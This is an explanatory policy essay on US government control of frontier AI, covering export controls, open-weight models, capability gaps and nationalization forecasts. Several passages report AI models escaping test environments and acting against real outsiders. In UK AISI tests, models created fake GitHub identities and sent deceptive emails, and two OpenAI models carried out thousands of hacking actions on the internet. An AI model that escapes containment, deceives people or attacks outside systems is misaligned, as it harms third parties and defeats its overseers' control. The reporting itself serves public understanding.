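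Thierer goes too far in treating all these arrangements as versions of the same mistake. The government's shares in Intel give it almost no power, and a tax paid in stock need not involve officials in technical decisions. The internet, his main example of what free markets can do, grew out of research the government paid for. His argument that competition reveals the best ideas works for products whose failures mostly harm their makers and buyers. But a model that escaped its developer's control or helped someone spread a disease would harm people who had never chosen to use it, and companies would not have to pay for that harm unless the law required it. Thierer accepts rules that apply to everyone, so he could support liability for damage or mandatory safety tests, which would address many of the dangers that lead others to propose a takeover.

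## What would tighter control do to open research and open-weight models?

Many universities, startups and independent researchers rely on published AI papers and on models that anyone can download. The harm they would suffer from tighter control depends on what officials restrict. A ban on publishing training methods would change little at the frontier labs, which already keep most of theirs secret. Limits on who may see the technology would do more damage, because so many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners. A ban on publishing model weights would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, who make the best downloadable models.

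### The directive that keeps university research open

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that scientists were helping the Soviet Union by publishing too freely. The same worry contributed to the NSA's disputes with cryptographers. In 1982, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

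President Ronald Reagan made this finding the basis of National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive says that the results of "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the government has to classify the work, and the agency paying for it must consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. A professor therefore usually knows from the start whether she may publish, although agencies must also periodically review existing grants.

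The directive protects less research than its reputation suggests. It covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it does not protect OpenAI or Anthropic. It also allows any restriction "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memo revealed a loophole. A president can also replace the directive without asking Congress.

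Later administrations kept it anyway. After the September 11 attacks, some defense agencies began limiting access to unclassified fundamental research. In a 2008 memo, the Pentagon told defense agencies to stop, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. The National Academies cite a 2010 Pentagon memo as the most recent reaffirmation of the policy.

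The export regulations contain a similar exemption, which matters more in practice because it doesn't depend on who paid for the research. A university that develops a new training method and intends to publish it needs no license to let Chinese students work on the project. The exemption no longer applies if the university accepts secrecy, for instance by agreeing to study a company's unreleased model and keep the details confidential.

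### Foreign researchers and the deemed-export rule

Export law covers conversations as well as shipments. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology on a screen to a Canadian colleague in California can count as exporting it to Canada. The rule applies to people on work and student visas but not to permanent residents.

Officials can write controls that exempt foreign nationals in the United States. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, it let American companies keep sharing certain controlled technology and source code with Chinese nationals in the United States, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

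In June 2026 Commerce barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Reddie (2026) reports that they regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later. The license requirement for Fable 5 lasted until Commerce lifted it in a June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading of Commerce's original letter, any AI company could need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain its systems. On a narrower reading, Commerce was worried only about what these two models could do for hackers.

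If Commerce adopted the broad reading, its licensing office would struggle. According to a July letter to the head of the export-control bureau, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the average license application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and the Commerce Department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cite 17,801 approved applications for exports to China in the five years to September 2022, or about 3,600 a year. If the leading labs employed a few thousand foreigners between them and each needed a license, the labs alone could file that many applications. Two months is also a long time to keep a researcher away from her project in a field where companies replace their best models several times a year.

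Opening an office in London or Toronto would not help a lab much, because sending the technology there is an ordinary export. The lab could separate its staff by nationality, but that would be hard where a large fraction of the researchers are Chinese nationals, as Harris and Harris found.

Universities would fare better as long as they published everything. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, and most of their work would fall under the exemption for fundamental research. But a professor who wanted to examine a closed model under a confidentiality agreement would have to leave her foreign students out of the project or wait for licenses.

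Some people excluded by strict rules would take their skills elsewhere. In 1950 the government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile program. One case doesn't show how many AI researchers would leave, but even a few people with rare knowledge can help a rival a great deal.

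### The labs are already secretive

Frontier research used to be much more open. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. But OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying its most strategic papers on generative AI by six months.

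The labs also hide more of what their products do. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes defenses that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 against distillation, the practice of training a new model on another model's answers. One of them stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic adopted this defense without a government order, and it may also hinder safety researchers, who sometimes edit conversations to see how a model reacts to words it never wrote.

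So a federal ban on publishing training methods would mostly forbid what the labs have already stopped doing. But government secrecy would restrict more than commercial secrecy does. Researchers at private labs take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a classification rule backed by prison sentences would make that far riskier. Labs also publish a good deal of research on how their models misbehave, because it helps them recruit and loses them few customers. A security officer would have little reason to clear such a paper, since nobody would blame him for withholding a discovery that outsiders never heard about.

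### The exemption for open-weight models

A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall open weights that others have already copied. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this a persistent and irreversible risk when a model has dangerous abilities.

The White House nevertheless left open-weight models out of the voluntary review framework it showed companies in August (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but doesn't define either phrase (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Officials told the companies that the framework might include open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI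 Framework to Open Models*).

The exemption looks backward if judged by risk alone, because open-weight releases are the only ones that officials can never undo. But a voluntary American review would have little influence over developers in China. Nolan found that some American open-weight companies expect the exemption to help them catch up with the leaders, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could still choose to submit a model for review.

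Washington has talked tougher about Chinese open models than it has acted. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using deceptive queries to copy an American system. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not put any of the developers on its export blacklist over distillation. Later that month it barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. Beijing protested, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. The ban restricts what federal employees may use but does not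 affect copies of DeepSeek's models on everyone else's computers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for limiting American open models depends heavily on how soon a foreign developer would release an equally good open model. In 2026, several groups measured the gap between open and closed models, usually by finding how long ago the best closed model was about as capable as the best open model is now.

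CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The center's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released on June 16, matched a closed model from December in general ability and one from February in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the research group's own estimates, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's.

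| Who measured the gap | Open models tested | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Several, including GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

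UK AISI found that the gap it measured had shrunk from between six and ten months. The table as a whole shows no clear trend, partly because the groups use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, so the smaller estimates may somewhat understate the gap.

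How close Kimi K3 comes to the best American models depends on the test. It beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and it cost 40% less to use. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead had collapsed. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi never got code of its own choosing to run on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, Kimi got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

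However, Kimi completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so this is weaker evidence about real companies than it sounds. Two months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had come much closer to the American models at hacking. For controlling dangerous releases, roughly half a year is a reasonable working estimate of the gap.

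### What an American limit could achieve

Suppose the US government barred an American lab from publishing the weights of the best hacking model in the world. If a Chinese developer published an equally good model six months later, the ban would have given defenders a useful six months to find and fix the flaws that such a model can exploit. UK AISI regards the gap as preparation time for defenders who can already use the strongest closed models.

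The three leading American labs already keep their best models closed, though. American developers that do publish weights, such as Nvidia, would mostly be releasing models weaker than the best Chinese ones. Banning those releases would hardly hinder attackers, who could download GLM-5.3 instead, but it would inconvenience American businesses. The House Homeland Security Committee requested documents from companies including Airbnb and DoorDash, and concluded that firms choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as frontier models. It also found that the United States has no open model to match them on price and performance. Its first recommendation, under the heading "Build the American Alternative", is close to the opposite of a ban.

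The Biden administration's export controls on model weights reflected the same reasoning. They exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to another analysis by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. As open models improved, the controls would have exempted more closed ones. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters that the controls are still formally in effect, although the Trump administration does not enforce them.

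Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that limits on closed models no longer serve a purpose either, because freely available models have nearly caught up. That underrates how much a hospital or power company can do with a few months' delay. But the delay helps only people who fix their software quickly, and this has become harder. Firefox's code is public, so its security fixes are visible before users receive them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per attack, and that each attack needed only a click from the victim.

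An American limit on open-weight models would be more useful if Beijing restricted Chinese models too. The House committee relays reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, nobody would be ready to publish what Washington had suppressed. American labs might also extend their lead over Chinese developers by protecting their closed models better, since the committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities copied from them. Nobody has measured how much slower Chinese developers would be without the copying.

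### Outside checking against outside misuse

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out what is wrong with a model. Someone who pays to use a closed model sees only its answers. Researchers can study the calculations inside an open-weight model, retrain it, or remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. An American ban on publishing weights would not end this research, because Chinese models would still be available and are only months behind. But researchers can't tell from an experiment on a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 whether Claude or GPT has a particular hidden fault, since each company trains its models differently.

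Testers with special access can partly make up for this. In July, UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of several closed models with internet access and with important safeguards turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real programs. The institute's researchers still don't fully understand why the models left the test environment.

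Those testers work for a foreign government. Commerce's June 12 letter barred foreign nationals everywhere from Mythos 5, and if it had stayed in force through July, the institute would have needed a US license to investigate the model's behavior. The August framework might also interrupt safety work inside the labs. Axios reported that under its 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models" while the models are in secure facilities. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, the people who know a model best might have less chance to examine it in the month before its launch.

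Secrecy also favors whoever is in the room. Nolan found smaller labs worried that the unpublished framework would help entrench the large ones.

Open models have also been used to harm people. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the fall used a tool built on an open DeepSeek model, and no company could cut off his access. Publishing a model can help a military rival as well. In 2024 it emerged that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's open Llama model for intelligence work. That danger has probably shrunk now that China's own open models are better than America's.

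Supporters of open models can point to at least one good example. Between July 9 and 13, two OpenAI models that had escaped a closed test carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to Hugging Face, which hosts open models and was one of the targets. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which often run old software and have few specialists. Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, so its success is better evidence of what skilled defenders can do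 with an open model than of what ordinary ones will do.

### Options between open and closed

A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November, after watching for misuse. The same approach would suit open-weight models, because the company could sell access first and publish the weights only after outsiders had tested the model. Moonshot did a short version of this with Kimi K3, putting the model online on July 16 and scheduling the weights for July 27. The American and British institutes published their assessment on July 23. Eleven days was too short for thorough testing, and the institutes had no power to stop the release even if they found something alarming. An American rule could set a longer interval and give officials that power for the few models that are clearly more dangerous than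 anything already available to download.

That last condition would keep the rule from punishing American developers for releasing abilities that Zhipu has already given away. The rule would almost never apply at present, because an American company would have to publish a model near the closed frontier to trigger it. It would impose little burden and would matter most if a leading lab decided to release its best models openly.

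Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but saying the models should still face risk reviews. An article in Just Security suggests one set of tests for every model, open or closed, American or foreign, covering risks such as hidden backdoors and how easily a stranger can hijack the model. NIST, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, can already write such standards but cannot make anyone follow them. Even so, a bank deciding between two free models would have a reason to choose the one that passed, and a cloud company might decline to host one that failed.

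Officials can also restrict some parts of an AI system and leave others open. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) separate a system into components such as computing power, data, source code, weights and the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Publishing the instructions, or a description of the training data, would help outsiders check a model without letting them run it. Publishing only the weights lets anyone use the model but doesn't show outsiders what went into it.

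For closed models, the obvious compromise is to let vetted researchers examine them under supervision, on the lab's own computers if necessary. UK AISI's results suggest that this finds real problems. It works less well if the company chooses the researchers, since it can leave out its harshest critics, or if export rules exclude foreigners. A government agency or a group of universities could choose the researchers, and Commerce could exempt them from the deemed-export rule, as it exempted some Chinese nationals from the chip controls in 2022. Researchers would also need a right to publish their findings after a short delay for repairs, because otherwise their work would mostly end up as private advice to the company.

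An institution can do both classified and open research if it keeps the two well apart. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology does its secret defense research at Lincoln Laboratory, on an Air Force base some miles from campus, while its ordinary departments keep publishing. Directive 189 encourages the same division by making agencies consider classification before research begins. A frontier lab could put a military version of its model and the government's hacking tests in a guarded building, and let everyone else work under normal company rules.

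The division is harder to maintain in AI than in most defense research because the military and public versions start from the same weights. An improvement that an engineer discovers on the secret side may be just as useful on the public side, and she can't forget it when she switches to public work. Officials would have to decide whether to classify the improvement, which would slow the company's products, or allow it in public products. Labs would press them to allow it, usually with a good argument, since competitors abroad would probably soon find the same thing.

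## How well have predictions of rising state control held up?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays and *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, predicted when the government's role in AI would grow. Cheng and Katzke gave few dates but described the form that government control would take. By December 2026, all three had gotten some important things right, although the boldest predictions are for 2027 and later.

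### Aschenbrenner's project

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that "the mood in Washington will become somber" around 2026 or 2027. He thought one cause might be a model hacking critical systems on its own, and Mythos came close to that in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS.

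A survey of 111 national security practitioners, taken between April 30 and July 15, also suggests that they are worried about AI. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and over half put the risk of humans losing control of AI, with catastrophic results, at or above the level they found acceptable (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey was the first of its kind, so it can't be used to measure how much opinion had changed.

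Aschenbrenner's main prediction was that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". Elsewhere in the chapter he wrote that "by late 26/27/28 it will be underway". So far the labs have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no core team has moved to a secure site. The earliest of his dates has almost passed, but the latest extends to the end of 2028.

He predicted the cause of the alarm more accurately than the response. He thought people who proposed licensing or safety standards were making a "category error", because the government would never let a startup develop superintelligence. Washington's actions in 2026 (early access to models, export licenses, promises to hire auditors) look much more like the measures he dismissed than like his project.

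### Cheng and Katzke's levers

Cheng and Katzke predicted that Washington would exert "progressively greater power over frontier AI development as national security concerns arise". They thought it "would only turn to total nationalization as a last resort". In the discussion under their essay, they guessed that government involvement would grow over two to five years, or by sometime between 2026 and 2029.

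This describes 2026 fairly well. Officials used two of the listed kinds of lever when they restricted who could use Anthropic's models and delayed a broad release by OpenAI. They have talked about a third, government shareholding. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in early June Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets. But the government has not put its own people in charge of a lab or rationed computing power. The Cairo Review concluded in June that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization" but that soft nationalization was "already underway".

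They expected that Washington would not slow frontier development without China's agreement. That has held too, since officials have delayed releases but have not limited training.

The claim that control would increase "progressively" has held up less well, because oversight shrank for fifteen months after January 2025 while models improved quickly. The prediction is also easy to satisfy because soft nationalization covers so many measures. Aschenbrenner's prediction was riskier, so he would deserve more credit if it came true.

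### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story about a fictional American lab called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release its best model, Agent-2, to the public. The next month it shows the model to officials, who care most about its hacking ability. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos nine months ahead of the story's schedule.

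| Date in the scenario | What happens | Closest real event by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalize its AI research | None known; Beijing still steers private companies |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon "quietly but significantly" expands its contracts with OpenBrain | Large contracts from 2025, then a public break with Anthropic |
| February 2027 | The president decides against nationalization but adds security terms to OpenBrain's contract | A draft Senate bill mentions nationalization |
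| May 2027 | Everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance | No such rule; foreign staff at Anthropic briefly lost access to two models |
| August 2027 | The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to give rivals' data centers to OpenBrain | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 |
| October 2027 | Officials join OpenBrain's leaders on a committee that manages the company | None |

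Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

AI 2027's biggest error so far is in how it predicted the government would treat the leading lab. In the scenario, that lab, OpenBrain, stays close to the White House, which supports it against its competitors. The actual administration blacklisted the company whose model it most wanted, over a dispute about permitted uses that has no equivalent in the scenario.

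Most of the government's steps in the scenario are not due until 2027. The authors later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If AGI takes longer, the clearances and the committee could also come later, so a missed date would not refute the predicted order of events.

### The expectation that deregulation would last

After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025, there was good reason to expect a hands-off policy for the rest of his term. Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction site, gave only a 20% chance that the government would require labs to run safety evaluations by 2025.

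People who expected deregulation to last were right until the spring of 2026. They are still right about legislation, because no federal statute requires a license or a safety test for a frontier model. Analysts disagreed about whether the June 2 executive order changed anything. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called it a "fundamental shift". CSIS thought that worries about Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach, since the largest developers had already agreed to government testing. CSIS was more accurate about the order itself, but officials sent Anthropic the export-control letter ten days later, and their approach was no longer hands-off.

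### Does oversight follow capability?

Aschenbrenner, Cheng and Katzke, and *AI 2027* all predict that more capable models will lead officials to tighten their control. If they are right, government action should follow soon after big advances.

| Advance or incident | Government act | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | Biden's order, October 30, 2023 | 230 days |
| The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model, January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order the same day | 0 days, but toward less oversight |
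| OpenAI releases GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | No new review of releases until June 2, 2026 | 299 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | 33 to 62 days, depending on the day in April |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Export-control letter, June 12, 2026 | 3 days |
| OpenAI launches GPT-5.6, June 26, 2026 | Officials ask for a limited preview | None: they asked before the launch |
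| OpenAI models escape a test and attack outside computers, July 9–13, 2026 | White House accord, September 29, 2026 | 78 days after the attacks ended |

The lags were much shorter in 2026 than in 2023, which supports the causal claim, but the 2025 rows are evidence against it. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 was released, but this was a coincidence, because he had promised to do so long before R1 came out. The revocation still shows that an election can outweigh a technical advance. GPT-5 and the other advances of 2025 led to no new review for months.

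Seven pairs chosen with hindsight can't establish a cause. In the pair with the three-day lag, officials reacted to a reported way around Fable's safeguards and to fears about foreign armies, rather than to capability in general. Models kept improving after July, but no further forced delay had become public by early December. Officials may have been satisfied with their new framework, or they may have used it to delay releases privately.

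### Other explanations for 2026

Hacking ability alone may explain the change better than general ability does. If so, a model that transformed medicine or office work but hacked no better than its predecessor would reach the public without interference. The June order fits this explanation because its threshold covers only hacking, even though 70% of respondents in the survey Mauro describes said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. But in October the White House task force asked for advice on biosecurity and on control of the models themselves, so officials' concerns may be broadening.

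If a feud with Anthropic were driving officials' decisions, they would treat the company worse than competitors with equally dangerous models, and to some extent they did. CSIS describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, which went to selected companies and agencies, as similar in ability to Mythos, yet OpenAI received no export-control letter. The feud is also the best explanation for the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which came before Mythos. But it can't explain why officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, or why they wanted promises from six companies.

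Public opinion is a weaker explanation. According to CSIS, polls show that Americans overwhelmingly want federal regulation of AI, even if it slows innovation. But Trump privately signed an order about hacking, the agencies kept their framework secret, and the task force set deadlines for the companies a month after the November midterms. An administration trying to win votes would presumably have acted in public, on subjects such as jobs and data centers, and lost interest after the election. The September accord fits this explanation better, because Trump published it five weeks before the midterms.

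If the labs' lobbying were decisive, rules would end up weaker than officials first proposed, and in the spring they did. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but CSIS reports that the industry and other parts of the White House resisted. The final order also asked for a shorter period of early access than the draft. Lobbying therefore helps explain why the order was mild, but not why Trump issued one. It also doesn't explain the June 12 letter, which Anthropic plainly did not want.

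Predictions of state control may also help bring it about. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his account "performative", meaning it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. His essays did influence forecasters. Manifold's market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* rose 15 points when they came out. If the essays had also influenced officials, we would expect officials to tighten control even without a new demonstration of danger, and to justify it by the race to superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for an AGI "Manhattan Project" later in 2024 fits that description, but the interventions of June 2026 do not, because officials justified them by citing hacking and foreign military use.

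The causal claim is most convincing when limited to skills that threaten something officials already protect, such as banks or military networks. Officials react quickly when a model shows such a skill, but general progress can continue for a long time without prompting them to act. A good test would be a model that greatly sped up AI research but hacked no better than existing ones. *AI 2027* implies that such a model would alarm the White House, but if hacking ability is what prompts officials to act, they would mostly leave the model alone.

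### What forecasters expect

Estimates of the chance of nationalization range from 4% to 75%, largely because the questions define it differently. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts who would build the first AI at a very advanced level, assuming that somebody in the United States did so by 2035. On average, the respondents gave a 34% chance to a government-led project, including only 4% for a nationalized company. The other 30 points consisted of 14% for a consortium, 9% for a single contractor, 4% for a government laboratory and 3% for a company under legal compulsion.

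Some definitions of nationalization leave out the most plausible forms of control. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* includes majority government ownership in its test for "hard" nationalization, so a small shareholding with a veto would not meet that criterion. Another Manifold question, about the first nationalization of a lab, excludes relationships like those between the government and military contractors. Aschenbrenner expected that kind of relationship, so the project he predicted could begin on schedule without counting as nationalization.

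Other definitions may include too much. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* counts the power to override the company's leaders on core decisions about deploying its models. Commerce arguably used such a power for 18 days in June. Another Manifold question was whether OpenAI would be nationalized "or have the Defense Production Act applied to it", though the government could apply the Act just by demanding information.

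Whether an event counts toward a forecast can also depend on its timing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The June 12 letter did not count, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier.

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, has the broadest question about state control with a fair number of participants, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). Kalshi, a real-money exchange, has a similar question about "operational control", and PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI show its prices. Metaculus also has a question for softer measures, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), but only three people had answered it.

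| Source | Event | Date of estimate | Chance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | November 2024 | 37% | 67 |
| Manifold | Nationalization of a top US lab by 2030 | February 2025 | 42% | Not shown |
| Metaculus | US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | Autumn 2025 | 20% | 82 |
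| Metaculus | The same | June 2026 | 23% | 111 |
| Metaculus | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | October 2025 | 75% | 3 |
| Metaculus | Mandatory security clearances for research leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028 | October 2025 | 36% | Not shown |
| Metaculus | US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 | June 2026 | 40% | 106 |
| PredictMarketCap | Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi) | March 2026 | 37% | Not shown |
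| Octagon AI | The same (Kalshi) | Early June 2026 | 40% | Not shown; 419 contracts traded |
| Manifold | Functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | April 2026 | 14% | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | US, UK or EU restricts an initial release by 2030 | May–June 2026 | 50% | Median of an expert panel |

Kalshi's 40% is higher than Metaculus's 23% partly because Kalshi's question runs a year longer. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 23% by the end of 2028 would become about 30% by the end of 2029. The remaining gap may reflect differences in wording or thin trading. Kalshi's price fell nine points on April 16 and recovered fully two days later, and Octagon AI could find no reason for the swing.

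The events of early 2026 barely changed the Metaculus estimate, which rose by three points between the autumn of 2025 and June. Such a small change is reasonable if people read "take control" as running a company, since no official was running one. The estimate is weak evidence of whether they expected officials to block releases or dictate how models are used. Separate questions about those powers would be more informative, such as whether a federal order will keep a finished model off the market for more than 30 days, or whether a lab will have to retrain a model against its wishes.
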